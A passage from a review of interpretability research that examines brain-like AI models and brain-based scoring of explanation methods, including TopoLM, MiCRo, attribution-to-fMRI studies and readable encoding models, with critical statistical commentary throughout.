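| Relying on the same regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Coarse similarity (THINGS) | 0.84* | 0.85* |
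| Coarse similarity (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Fine similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Fine similarity (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Whether networks that judge images as people do have more readable features depends on the kind of agreement. Models that grouped objects into the same broad kinds as people had more readable features, at least on THINGS, but those that agreed with people about fine differences or relied on the same parts of the image did not. A model may rely on the beagle's ears, as a person would, and still represent them in a way that no person would think to describe.

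With only six models, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant. The correlation between labeling regions and plausibility is −0.77, only a little weaker than the one for coarse similarity and opposite in sign. Colin and colleagues conclude that task performance and readability are largely independent, but the data can't rule out that better models tend to be less readable.

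They also tested more than two dozen correlations, of which one or two would be expected to reach significance by chance. The link between locality and plausibility remains significant after correcting for this, but the links with coarse similarity do not. The paper calls these figures rank correlations, but a rank correlation across six models without ties can't be 0.84 or 0.91. They are probably ordinary correlations, which a single unusual model can change a great deal.

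The pointing score's formula doesn't explain why locality did so well. A person clicking at random would score 0.75 − 0.5p_μ on average. In a focal map, a few high values pull the average above most of the pixels, so p_μ is large and random clicks score lower than on a diffuse map. If anything, the formula puts focal features at a disadvantage.

Zimmermann and colleagues, however, had looked for a similar effect among single units and found that neither how concentrated a unit's activity was within an image nor how rarely it responded reliably predicted whether people could read it. The two results are compatible because the other study compared the averages of six models, and a pattern among averages need not hold among the units of any one model. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the flawed test, and they studied units instead of features from sparse autoencoders. But someone choosing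 which features of a single network to show users shouldn't assume that the most focal ones will be the easiest to read.

Locality and coarse similarity may also rise together, as Colin and colleagues acknowledge, so either one's correlation with readability could be due to the other. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that most vision models they had tested in earlier work agreed poorly with human similarity judgments, but that a learned linear transformation of the models' representations could reduce the gap. To separate the effects of locality and coarse similarity, researchers could apply such a transformation and test whether the features become easier to name. Colin and colleagues suggest training on odd-one-out judgments for the same purpose. DINOv3, whose training promotes local features, did better than DINOv2 on all three readability measures. This fits the idea that locality helps,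 but the two models also differ in other ways.

### From behavior to the brain

None of these measures used brain recordings, and human-like behavior is a poor guide to how well a model matches the brain. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared 69 measures of how closely vision models resemble people or monkeys, some based on behavior and some on neurons. Across 80 models, the average correlation between pairs of measures was only 0.198. The two models that then led Brain-Score, which averages brain and behavior scores, ranked 71st and 75th on brain scores alone.

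Ahlert and colleagues also examined two measures like those Colin's team later used. Across 42 models, agreement with people's odd-one-out choices correlated more strongly with scores for the early visual area V1 than with scores for IT. No other measure correlated significantly with how much a model relied on the same image regions as people.

The two studies together don't show that models with high V1 scores have readable features, because two measures can each correlate positively with a third without correlating positively with each other. If readability correlates at 0.84 with odd-one-out choices, a brain score is certain to correlate positively with readability only if it correlates with those choices at more than about 0.54. Below that, the correlation between brain score and readability could be zero or negative.

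Hebart found that models with more widely shared dimensions predict macaque IT better, and that these dimensions are easier to interpret. This comes closer to the missing link, but the dimensions were extracted from similarities between objects, and people had not tried to locate or name them in a new image. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes an index of how interpretable a neuron is and checks it against people's answers. Researchers could use such an index to test more directly whether the units that best match neurons are also the most readable. However, the people took the forced-choice test, so the index may have the same flaw as that test.

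A direct test would compare models whose brain scores clearly differ. This is difficult, since several very different vision models effectively tied for most brain regions in a study by Höfling and colleagues. Researchers could avoid this problem by deliberately changing a model's match with the brain, as Merlin and Toneva did with language models. They measured what information about language their models contained, but the same models could be used to test whether features become harder to read when the match with the brain is lost.

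### Brain-like maps

Some researchers instead design networks to resemble the brain and describe them as more interpretable. Neighboring neurons in the brain often respond to similar things, so neuroscientists can map regions for faces or language. Ordinary networks have no such layout. *Topoformer* (2025) adds one to a language model and argues that this spatial order makes the brain "more naïvely interpretable" than modern networks.

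Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, placed the 784 units of each layer part of a small language model on a 28-by-28 grid. They then trained the model to predict the next word and also to give neighboring units similar activity. The second goal adds a penalty for each layer part:

penalty = ½ (1 − corr(r, d))

Here r lists the correlations between the activities of pairs of units, and d lists the inverse of the distance between the units in each pair. The penalty is lowest when nearby units have similar activity and distant units do not. The training used no brain data.

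Units that preferred verbs or nouns formed patches on the grid, as in human cortex. Rathi and colleagues measured the clustering with Moran's I, which is near 0 if a unit's preference is unrelated to its neighbors' and near 1 if it closely matches theirs. TopoLM scored 0.48, and a control model trained without the penalty scored 0.11. After the team blurred the maps to imitate an fMRI scanner, TopoLM's score rose to 0.81 and the control's to 0.60, compared with 0.96 for human fMRI data.

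The abstract describes TopoLM's clusters as "semantically interpretable." But the team found the verb and noun patches by presenting words that neuroscientists had already sorted into verbs and nouns. A person trying to read the model must instead start with a patch and work out what it responds to. The main evaluations cover clustering, language tests and brain scores, and none measures whether people can do this.

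Strong clustering doesn't show that a patch has a meaning either. Rathi and colleagues found that, before blurring, a version of Topoformer scored 0.66 on the same verb and noun test, higher than TopoLM, even though only about 11 percent of its units distinguished significantly between verbs and nouns.

TopoLM's map did not improve its brain score, which was 0.78, compared with 0.80 for the control. Shuffling a layer's units around the grid would destroy the map but, like rotating the layer, would leave the score unchanged. Because the two models learned from the same text and match the brain about equally well, they would suit an experiment on whether the layout helps people interpret the units. If people could name TopoLM's patches more accurately than groups of units from the control, the layout would probably be the reason.

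### Brain-like modules

Other designs divide a network into parts named after systems in the brain. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) converted existing language models into a design called MiCRo, which has four "experts" in each layer, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. A component called a router chooses an expert for each token.

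In an example from EPFL, the Swiss university where most of the team works, someone is splitting a restaurant bill among friends, one of whom has lost his job and is too proud to mention it. The router sends the numbers to the logic expert and the words about the friend's situation to the social expert. A user can also suppress an expert to change how the model responds.

Each expert's name comes from the first stage of training, when the team trained it on a small set of examples chosen for its role. The team then trained the router on the same examples, and finally the whole model on a much larger set. This last stage could have blurred the roles, so the team tested them by removing one expert at a time. According to the project page for *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social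 expert slightly raised them. On broader tests, some groups of questions depended on one expert and others on several.

The team also borrowed a method from neuroscience that locates brain systems by comparing responses to two kinds of material, such as hard and easy problems. It picked out the language and logic experts as intended. In an early version of the work, the test for reasoning about other people's thoughts did not pick out the social expert. AlKhamissi and colleagues thought this was probably because the test had too few items.

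MiCRo's developers conclude that it is "both more human-like and more human-interpretable." The removal experiments are good evidence that the logic expert's name is accurate, and many explanations lack such evidence. The abstract and project page list routing patterns, removal experiments, brain-inspired tests, reasoning benchmarks and a comparison with human behavior in psychology experiments, but none of these measures whether a person shown the routing understands or predicts the model better. EPFL also says the design makes it easier to see how the model is "thinking," but doesn't describe a test with users.

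Knowing which expert handled a word may not tell a user much. From the label "logic", a user might infer that the model treated the bill as arithmetic, but not whether the model will divide it correctly. To test this, researchers could show one group of people the routing for some questions and another group only the questions and answers. Both groups would then predict which new questions the model would get wrong with the logic expert removed.

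Routing patterns can also suggest a division of labor that isn't there. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) examined Cohere's Command A+, a much larger language model with 128 experts. The team recorded which experts the router used and decided in advance how to group them, then disabled experts to see what the model lost. The apparent modularity "mostly dissolves," according to the paper's subtitle. A user therefore shouldn't trust an expert's label based on routing alone, though this doesn't refute the results for MiCRo, whose experts had assigned roles from the start.

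Two other papers bear on how closely such modules resemble the brain. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models can develop a modular organization on their own, and *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) reports that models specialized for one kind of thinking better match the brain system for it. If the second result holds up, researchers could compare specialized and ordinary models to test whether people more accurately predict the ones that better match the brain.

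## What happens when explanation methods are scored against brain recordings?

Researchers can give brain scores to explanations as well as to networks. If an attribution method gives every word in a story a number, they can use those numbers, instead of the network's activity, to predict the brain activity of people listening to the story. They can then rank attribution methods by how accurate the predictions are, without asking anyone whether the explanations make sense.

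### Attribution scores as predictors

Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh tested explanation methods against brain recordings in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*. They used fMRI recordings of 147 people listening to stories, and the language models GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2. Each model processed the stories in overlapping windows of ten words. For each window, four attribution methods scored how much each word contributed to the model's prediction of the next word.

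| Method | How it scores a word |
|---|---|
| Gradient Norm | How strongly the prediction reacts to a tiny change in the word's embedding |
| Gradient × Input | The same reaction, multiplied by the embedding itself |
| Integrated Gradients | The reaction added up along a path from a blank input to the real one |
| Erasure | The change in the prediction when the word is missing or masked |

The window moved forward one word at a time, so each word received ten scores, one for each position in the window. These ten scores replaced the hundreds or thousands of unit activities in an ordinary encoding model. The scanner took a reading every 1.5 seconds, so the team summed the lists of scores for all the words spoken in each interval. They used ridge regression to predict each voxel's response from the sums for the current interval and the five before it. They tested the predictions on continuous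 stretches of the story, which largely avoids the problem with random splits.

The scores are for the word that actually came next, even if the model predicted another. Suppose GPT-2 predicts "cat" after "The dog chased the", but the next word in the story is "postman". The scores then show what made "postman" more or less likely. These scores suit a comparison with people who heard "postman", but a user asking why GPT-2 predicted "cat" would need different ones.

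Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a word's list can also contain information about later words, because each of its ten scores depends on a different upcoming word. They describe ten words as roughly one second of speech, but at the pace of these stories, ten words take three to four and a half seconds. The predictors may therefore contain information about words that the listener won't hear for several seconds.

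Gradient Norm and Gradient × Input predicted brain activity significantly better than Integrated Gradients and Erasure. The predictions were best in the primary auditory cortex, where they reached about 60 percent of the noise ceiling and were better than predictions from the models' internal activity.

The best match was in the primary auditory cortex, which is odd because that region processes sound and the models saw only text. Rahimi and colleagues therefore tested whether the scores only reflected simple properties of the speech. Their baseline used the loudness of the recording, its energy in 128 frequency bands and the number of words in each interval. Gradient Norm and Gradient × Input still explained some variance that the baseline did not, so sound and word rate do not fully account for their match to the brain.

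The ranking of the four methods is less secure. The team ran this control only on the two leading methods, so it is unclear whether they would still lead if all four were corrected the same way. The two leading methods never give negative scores, so the sum of their scores tends to grow with the number of words spoken. A method whose scores vary little from word to word will track word rate especially well, which may raise its rank.

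Another difference is that Erasure measured the change in the next word's probability, while the other three methods used the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. The actual next word in a story often has a very low probability, so removing a word from the context may barely change that probability. This could explain some of Erasure's disadvantage.

### What changed between the two versions

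In the April 2025 version of their paper, Rahimi and colleagues called Gradient Norm and Gradient × Input the most biologically plausible methods. They proposed brain alignment as an objective way to evaluate explanations, and suggested that explanations closer to brain activity may be easier for users to understand. In the current version, they say alignment should not be treated as validation on its own. They present it as a way to describe an explanation from the outside and to probe its biological plausibility.

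A further analysis in the paper gives a reason for caution. Conductance is an attribution method that measures how much of a word's effect on the prediction passes through a particular layer. In 2025, the team found that conductance from GPT-2's early layers best predicted activity in auditory areas, while conductance from deeper layers did better in areas further along in language processing. Layers that mattered more to GPT-2's predictions were also the best match for more voxels, with a correlation of 0.97 across its 12 layers. The team took this as support for using attributions to study how the brain predicts words.

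The current version includes a less interesting explanation for the last layer. A language model of this kind reads its next-word prediction from the final position in the text. After the last layer, no further step can bring in information from earlier positions, so nearly all of that layer's conductance belongs to the newest word. A word's ten scores are therefore close to

(0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)

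where the 1 stands for the window in which the word was newest. If four words fall within one 1.5-second interval, the sum is

(0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4)

The last number is a count of the words. The last layer's conductance matched activity across much of the cortex, but counting the words in a timed transcript would have given almost the same predictor.

This finding applies only to the last layer's conductance, not to the four methods in the original ranking. A layer's importance also still correlates with its match to the brain, but more weakly. For GPT-2 the correlation is now 0.87. For Llama 2 it is 0.91 and stays high without the last layer, but it falls to 0.57 without the first three and last three layers. For Phi-2, the same exclusion reduces it to 0.45, which is not significant.

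The team also tried to explain why the early layers match auditory areas. These layers distinguish more between types of words, such as nouns and prepositions, and in GPT-2 this sensitivity was highest in the layers that best matched auditory areas. The pattern was absent in Llama 2 and reversed in Phi-2, so Rahimi and colleagues leave the question open for those two models.

The last layer shows that an accurate explanation can match the brain for a reason unrelated to its accuracy. The explanation is accurate because this layer does act almost entirely on the newest word. But the match comes from adding up the scores over time, which turns them into a word count, so it isn't evidence that the last layer and the brain weigh words alike.

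Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, whose own study follows, had already treated the earlier result as a point in favor of Gradient × Input. They cite the 2025 version as having shown that the method produces "biologically meaningful attributions". A user who read only that description could easily take it as a sign that the method explains models well.

### Which words drive each prediction

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) predicted brain activity from a language model's activity, as in an ordinary encoding model, rather than from attribution scores. They then used attribution to find out which words had mattered to that prediction.

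Proietti and colleagues used five language models, with one to two billion parameters each, and the *Harry Potter* brain recordings that Merlin and Toneva also used. They traced the error in predicting brain activity back through the regression and the language model to the individual words. They also traced the model's next-word prediction error back to the words, so each word had one score for each task.

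To compare the two sets of scores, they picked out the most important words for each task. At a threshold of 10 percent, for example, these are the fewest words that together carry at least 10 percent of the total attribution. If B is the set for brain activity and N is the set for next-word prediction, then

overlap = number of words in both B and N / number of words in B, N or both

An overlap of 1 means the two sets are identical, and 0 means they share no words. Suppose a model reads "Beagles chased two children around the" and the attributions, in percent of the total, are as follows.

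| Word | For the next word | For brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Beagles | 5 | 30 |
| chased | 20 | 20 |
| two | 8 | 6 |
| children | 12 | 25 |
| around | 25 | 15 |
| the | 30 | 4 |

At a threshold of 50 percent, N contains "the" and "around", B contains "Beagles" and "children", and the overlap is 0. At 70 percent, both sets gain "chased", so they share one word out of five and the overlap is 0.2. At 90 percent, N contains every word except "Beagles", and B contains "Beagles", "children", "chased" and "around". They share three words out of six, so the overlap is 0.5. The overlap always rises to 1 once both sets include every word, so the low thresholds are the most informative about whether the two tasks depend on the same words.

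In the real data, the overlap was only about 0.1 to 0.2 among the words carrying the top 10 percent of attribution. Two sets of equal size with that overlap share between 18 and 33 percent of their words. The overlap passed 0.8 only at a threshold of 98 percent. At the low thresholds it was still above chance, since random sets of the same sizes shared almost no words. The result held with two other attribution methods, including Gradient × Input, and with recordings of people reading stories from a radio show.

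Next-word prediction depended more on grammatical information and on words at the very beginning and end of the context, while brain prediction depended more on meaning and on story elements such as characters and verbs of speech. Brain prediction also drew on a broader range of recent words.

Proietti and colleagues checked the attributions by replacing the top-scoring words with random ones. This greatly increased the error in next-word prediction, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen words had little effect. Brain prediction got much worse even when the replaced words were chosen at random, and replacing the top-scoring words hurt it as much or more. The team explains this by proposing that brain prediction draws on information spread over many words, so no small group of words is critical.

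That is plausible, but then the check gives weaker support to the brain attributions. If these are less accurate, their errors could explain some of the disagreement between the tasks. Random variation between runs is an unlikely cause, because repeating the whole procedure with three random seeds and Gradient × Input picked out almost exactly the same words. A useful comparison would be the overlap between two attribution methods applied to the same prediction. If that overlap were also around 0.2, the low overlap between the tasks would be much less striking.

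The brain attributions also describe the encoding model, not the reader. They show which words let a language model and a regression predict the scans, but the reader's brain could use the text differently. Proietti and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they suggest that their results on early words show how flexibly the brain uses context.

Even so, the study matters for scoring explanations against the brain, because the words that drive a model's next-word predictions are mostly different from the words that make it useful for predicting brain activity. A user who asks why the model expects "garden" after "around the" needs to know which words led to that prediction. An accurate explanation may therefore emphasize words that contribute little to the model's brain score, even when that score is good.

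### Brain match and usefulness to people

The suggestion that explanations closer to the brain may be easier to understand could be tested with users, but neither version of the paper by Rahimi and colleagues does so. The nearest comparison is the 2021 study of heat maps by Colin and colleagues, which included Gradient × Input. That method scored well against brain recordings, but it was among the least useful to people on both tasks where any heat maps helped.

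For other methods, too, matching the brain doesn't correspond neatly to helping people. Erasure matched brain recordings poorly, but Occlusion, its closest counterpart, significantly helped people on one task. Saliency, the closest counterpart of Gradient Norm, had mixed results with people.

This comparison is uncontrolled. One study used language models and had people listen to a story, while the heat-map study used image classifiers and had people predict a classifier's labels. A method can also behave differently on text and on images. The results do not show that brain match and usefulness conflict, but they give no reason to assume that the two go together.

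In the 2025 version, Rahimi and colleagues called for a quantitative comparison between brain-based and behavioral evaluation. Such a comparison could use one language model, one set of stories and the same four attribution methods. One group would listen to the stories in a scanner. Another would study the attribution scores for some passages and then predict the model's next words in new ones. If the method with the highest brain score also helped the second group most, that would be the first direct evidence for using brain recordings in place of user studies.

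### How a brain score can penalize accuracy

A more basic objection to ranking explanation methods by brain match would apply even with perfect recordings. The argument has four steps.

1. A faithful explanation describes what the network computes, whether or not a brain does anything similar.
2. Some networks compute their outputs in ways that brains do not.
3. A faithful explanation of such a network will tend to match brain activity less well than an unfaithful one that describes what a brain would do.
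4. Ranking explanation methods by brain match will therefore sometimes put the unfaithful explanation first.

The first step follows from the definition of faithfulness, and the second has plenty of support. The husky-or-wolf classifier relied on snow and grass, whereas a person would look at the animal. Good performance doesn't guarantee a match with the brain either, since Merlin and Toneva weakened BERT's match without significantly changing how well it predicted words.

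In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument about explanations that people write or mark up. In one example, they trained a version of BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about passages of text, and it got 65.7 percent right. When they deleted the questions and left only the passages and possible answers, the model still chose the same answer 64 percent of the time, and it usually lost little confidence.

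A person asked to mark the words that matter would certainly mark the question. For many of these answers, a faithful attribution method would give the question little weight, and would therefore score lower when compared with the person's marks. Ju and colleagues conclude that human annotations should not be the ground truth for attribution scores. Colin and colleagues make the same criticism of image benchmarks, which assume that a classifier relies on the features people use. Replacing annotations with brain recordings removes the annotators' opinions but keeps this assumption.

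The third step is the most open to dispute, because it depends on how researchers measure the match. Suppose that a network ignores exactly the words to which a voxel responds most. Over four intervals, the faithful attribution scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the voxel's responses are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. These could hardly disagree more. But a regression can give the scores a weight of −1 and add a constant:

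predicted response = 1 − attribution score

This predicts all four responses perfectly. An encoding model like the one Rahimi and colleagues used can therefore give a high brain score to a faithful explanation of a network that is nothing like a brain. In a real case, the last layer's conductance described the network faithfully but matched the brain recordings for an unrelated reason.

A flexible regression will not always penalize a faithful explanation, but only because it does not test whether the network and the brain treat the same words as important. Researchers could use a stricter measure, such as the direct correlation between attribution scores and brain responses, with no fitted weights. In the example, that correlation would be −1, and the faithful explanation would rank last. Stricter measures reward explanations more for agreeing with the brain, so the objection applies more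 strongly to them.

A method can even score well without describing the network. *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (2022) compares attribution methods on networks that infer a person's mental state from a brain scan. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCam produced the maps that most resembled the group's average brain activity. But the input to these networks is already a map of brain activity, so a procedure that returned it unchanged could also resemble the group's map while giving no information about the network. The similarity alone can't establish which method best explains the network's decision.

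*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes the same risk for explanations in words. A text generator trained on human-written explanations may learn to produce convincing ones, but nothing guarantees that they describe the model. Tuning an attribution method to raise its brain score could cause the same problem.

### If the network is already known to be brain-like

Supporters of brain-based evaluation can reasonably reply that if other evidence shows that a network works like a brain, a faithful explanation of the network should match brain activity. The recordings played no part in producing the explanation, so a match would be independent evidence for it.

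How much it counts depends on how sure one is about the network, and on what the alternatives are. Suppose a faithful explanation has an 80 percent chance of matching the brain well if the network is brain-like and a 20 percent chance if it is not. A rival method ignores the network and highlights whatever people usually find important. It has a 50 percent chance of matching in either case. If q is the probability that the network is brain-like, a match favors the faithful method by a factor of

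(0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)) / 0.5

At q = 0.9 the factor is about 1.5, so a match is modest evidence of faithfulness. At q = 0.5 it is exactly 1, so a match is no evidence either way. At q = 0.3 it is about 0.8, so a match is evidence against faithfulness. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the reply depends on independent evidence about the network. But if the rival method matched the brain 80 percent of the time, a match would never be evidence of faithfulness, even if the network were certain to be brain-like.

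Some evidence suggests that the resemblance between language models and the brain goes beyond overall scores. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* compared 17 language models with brain signals from people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. Early layers best matched early brain responses, and deeper layers best matched later ones. The reply requires independent support like this, which concerns the order of processing as well as the information present.

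But the similarity depended on model size and context. Rahimi and colleagues mainly used GPT-2, the smallest of their three models, and gave all three only ten words of context when computing attributions. The evidence for brain-like processing is therefore weakest for conditions like theirs. Yang and colleagues also found evidence against it. In three languages, the best-predicted brain regions hardly changed from early to late layers, although fMRI is too slow to show the order of responses within a word.

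A network also has to resemble the brain in the respect that the explanation describes. Attribution scores for next-word prediction describe how much each earlier word affects the model's guess. A model's layers could follow the same order as brain responses and still weigh those words quite differently than the brain does. This is a serious possibility, because Proietti and colleagues found that the words that mattered for predicting brain responses were mostly not the ones the models used to predict the next word.

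The reply is also least helpful where users most need explanations. People often want to know why a network made a mistake that no person would make. The network has probably departed from human processing in those cases, even if it is brain-like most of the time, and a faithful explanation should show the departure. Supporters also can't assume that the problem will fade as networks improve, if the title of *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) is right.

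Researchers could test the objection and the reply together by using networks whose strategies they have controlled. They could train one image classifier to tell huskies from wolves by the background and another to rely on the animal, then check both by swapping the backgrounds. This would avoid general metrics of faithfulness, which Sun describes as proxies that can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. The researchers would apply several attribution methods to both classifiers, add a control map that ignores the classifier, and score every map against the brain activity of people looking at the same photographs.

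If the reply is right, the faithful methods should beat the control for the classifier that relies on the animal. If the objection is right, they should do no better than the control, or do worse, for the classifier that relies on the background. In that case, an evaluator who didn't know which classifier was which couldn't tell from the brain scores alone whether a low-scoring map was a bad explanation or a good one of an unbrainlike network.

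## How much accuracy do readable models of the brain give up?

In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) set out to answer a common complaint about predicting brain activity with a deep network, which is that it only relates one black box to another. If a layer of a language model predicts a voxel well, a neuroscientist who wants to know what the voxel responds to learns only that the answer is somewhere in the layer. As *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) points out, one layer may contain thousands of features, and a good prediction does not show which of them carry the signal.

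A readable encoding model would avoid this problem. Each of its inputs is something a person can name, such as whether a sentence mentions a place, so its weights for a voxel describe what the voxel responds to. But it may predict less accurately, because the things people can name may leave out much of what a network has learned. Several teams have measured how much accuracy these models lose.

### Asking questions about a story

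Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, represented text as answers to yes-or-no questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, such as whether a sentence describes a physical action, and two smaller language models answered them for every run of ten words in a set of podcast stories. A ridge regression then used the answers, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, to predict the fMRI responses of three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of stories.

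The average correlation on held-out stories was 0.116, which was 7 percent lower than the best result from Meta's LLaMA models and 5 percent higher than that of the older model BERT. It was also 26 percent higher than that of Eng1000, an earlier readable model that describes each word by how often it occurs near each of 985 other words.

Few people could take in hundreds of weights for every voxel, so Benara and colleagues also tried shorter lists. For one participant, 29 questions gave a correlation of 0.122, compared with about 0.136 for the longer list and 0.118 for Eng1000. Making the model short enough to read through lowered the correlation by about 10 percent, in addition to any accuracy lost by using questions at all.

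In *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025) took verbal theories about what brain regions respond to and turned them into questions of this kind. According to a peer review of the paper in *Open reviews* (2026), a model with 35 questions predicted fMRI responses about as well as language-model activity with more than 1,000 dimensions.

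The reviewer generally believes the results but doubts that the comparison was fair. The language model did clearly better for one of the three participants. The questions did better for the other two, but for one of them this advantage disappeared when all voxels were included. Before fitting, the team compressed each person's roughly 100,000 voxels into 100 patterns, which may favor a smaller model. They also limited the language model to ten words of context. With electrode recordings, the 35 questions alone were among the weakest predictors.

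The reviewer suggests reducing the language model's activity to 35 dimensions too. If that model did equally well with small amounts of data, the questions' success would be due to their small number, not their readability.

The reviewer also asks whether maps of such questions explain much. Some voxels may respond when a story describes a journey, but labeling them "journey" doesn't explain what they are doing or why. Visual areas had positive weights for questions about texture and introspection, although the participants were only listening. Rotating the 35 answers would leave the predictions unchanged, so the score can't show that the brain uses these particular categories. The reviewer also objects to calling language models black boxes because, as Kar and colleagues noted, researchers have full access to them.

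A more recent model takes its categories from research on how the brain represents meaning. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) had four language models rate how strongly each of 65 properties, such as color, movement or pleasantness, applies to a word in its context. "Knife" can then get a lower pleasantness rating in a sentence about an injury than in one about chopping vegetables.

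To check the language models' ratings, the team asked 921 people to rate 323 pairs of words and properties. They rated each word alone and in sentences written to strengthen or weaken the property. The models' ratings reached 75 to 81 percent of the noise ceiling for people's ratings.

Kolling and colleagues then used the ratings to predict the brain activity of seven people listening to stories. Across the whole brain, the 65 properties did about as well as the 35 questions, and they did better in the angular gyrus, a region linked to combining the meanings of words. But activity from Llama 2 predicted brain activity better than the properties, as long as Llama 2 could use the context.

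### Eighteen features per voxel

Instead of writing a list of categories in advance, Lepori and colleagues took features from inside a language model. They used brain recordings of eight people who had each heard 200 varied sentences three times. They ran the same sentences through Google's Gemma 2 and used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activity of one layer, which has 2,304 units, as about 32,000 features. They also added surprisal, which measures how unexpected the model finds the words of a sentence. For a sentence of n tokens,

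surprisal = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

For each voxel, a lasso regression set the weights of most features to zero, keeping 18 features on average. A ridge regression then used the remaining features and surprisal to predict responses to sentences not used to fit either regression.

The team first tested the method on four groups of voxels that earlier research had characterized. One group responds most to sentences that are hard to process, and the others to easy, abstract or concrete sentences. In all four groups, the sparse features predicted responses nearly as well as the layer's own units. For the hard-to-process group, surprisal alone did about as well as the sparse features or the layer's units. In a separate dataset of people listening to nine stories, the sparse features again predicted responses nearly as well as the layer's own units.

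The comparison may understate how much accuracy readable models give up, because the lasso also selected among the layer's own units and kept a similar number of them. A regression using all 2,304 units might have done better, though with only 200 sentences it might have overfitted. The result is also relevant to the reviewer's question about the 35-question model, because a few well-chosen predictors can give good accuracy whether or not people can read them.

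Lepori and colleagues also report that their new method makes better predictions than Eng1000, Benara's 29 questions and a third readable model. The comparison put the questions at a disadvantage, because Benara and colleagues had selected them for other people and other texts, while the new method could choose from 32,000 features separately for every voxel.

Lepori and colleagues labeled each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly on the public website Neuronpedia. For example, they named one feature "Scenery" because it responds to descriptions of places. The regressions selected it for 156 of the 160 voxels in the abstract group, with a negative weight, so these voxels respond less when a sentence describes a place. This agrees with the earlier account of these voxels, based on human annotations of the sentences, which gives the label "Scenery" some support.

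The team reports no test of whether other people would choose the same names, or could use them to predict when a feature will be active. A name can also be wrong. Two of the features activate on the first token of any text. The team averages each feature's activation over a sentence, which gives these two higher values for sentences with fewer tokens, so in this model they measure the number of tokens. Someone who named them only from the texts would probably have missed this.

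Lepori and colleagues tested whether the same features would be selected again by splitting the sentences in half and repeating the analysis on each half. Of the 15 features selected most often in each half, 11 were the same. The overlap was much lower for individual voxels, where on average only 19 to 24 percent of the features selected in either half appeared in both. Halving such a small set of sentences makes any selection less stable, but a list of 18 features for one voxel is still less trustworthy than a feature that recurs across many voxels.

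The readable features also led the team to a cluster of 32 voxels that respond to content about people. These voxels respond reliably to language but don't fit the earlier categories. The team then searched for more voxels with the same profile. In five of the eight participants, 80 percent of those they found lay in a region associated with reasoning about other people's thoughts, compared with 23 percent of the other voxels that the same features predicted well.

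The 128 most general features predicted responses in the brain's language regions better than all the others combined. This may help explain why readable models lose so little accuracy in fMRI. Each voxel averages over many neurons, so finer distinctions made by individual neurons may cancel out. Readable models could lose more accuracy on recordings of single cells.

### Vision models written as code

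Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had AI agents write a model of the visual cortex as computer code. The agents were not allowed to train the model, so they had to choose every filter and weight themselves and explain each change. After each attempt, a fixed program used ridge regression to predict fMRI responses from the model's outputs and returned the score to the agents.

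The search ran for 600 attempts on recordings of five people viewing photographs. The best model has 865 lines of code. It starts with filters that detect edges at particular angles, as neurons in the primary visual cortex do. Later steps measure, for example, how sharply contours bend and whether the shading suggests a bump or a pit.

The team tested the finished model on four people from another dataset, fitting only new regression weights. The table shows the correlations with their brain activity. AlexNet is a trained image classifier.

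| Model | Early visual cortex | Ventral visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Best of seven earlier readable models | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| Model written by the agents | 0.443 | 0.317 |
| AlexNet | About the same as the agents' model | 0.391 |

In ventral cortex, the agents' model closed about 45 percent of the gap between the best earlier readable model and AlexNet. A regression that combined all seven earlier models reached only 0.283. Mehta and colleagues think depth probably explains the remaining gap. The agents wrote many short computations side by side, whereas training produces long chains of them.

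Someone can read the model's code without understanding the model. It has 9,996 outputs, which the team groups into 14 computations. The computations overlap so much that 88 to 96 percent of the variance the model explains, depending on the brain area, can't be attributed to any single one.

To test whether the model was understandable, the team had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 describe it in at most 200 words. New sessions of Claude then rebuilt it from the description alone. On the original five people, the rebuilt models scored 0.451 on average, compared with 0.488 for the original model and 0.430 for a standard edge-filter model. The description therefore preserved only about 37 percent of the original's advantage over the standard model. A person might recover even less, since the description relies on technical terms that Claude knows.

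Readable code also helped reveal a shortcut when an agent wrote a model of one person's responses to podcast stories. The model's score suddenly rose from 0.067 to 0.104, well above the 0.079 of GPT2-XL. The team read the new code and found that the added features represented only a word's position in the story. In nearly every scan, activity started unusually high and ended unusually low, whatever the story was about. Feghhi and colleagues had found a similar shortcut in other data, but only after building baselines to look for it.

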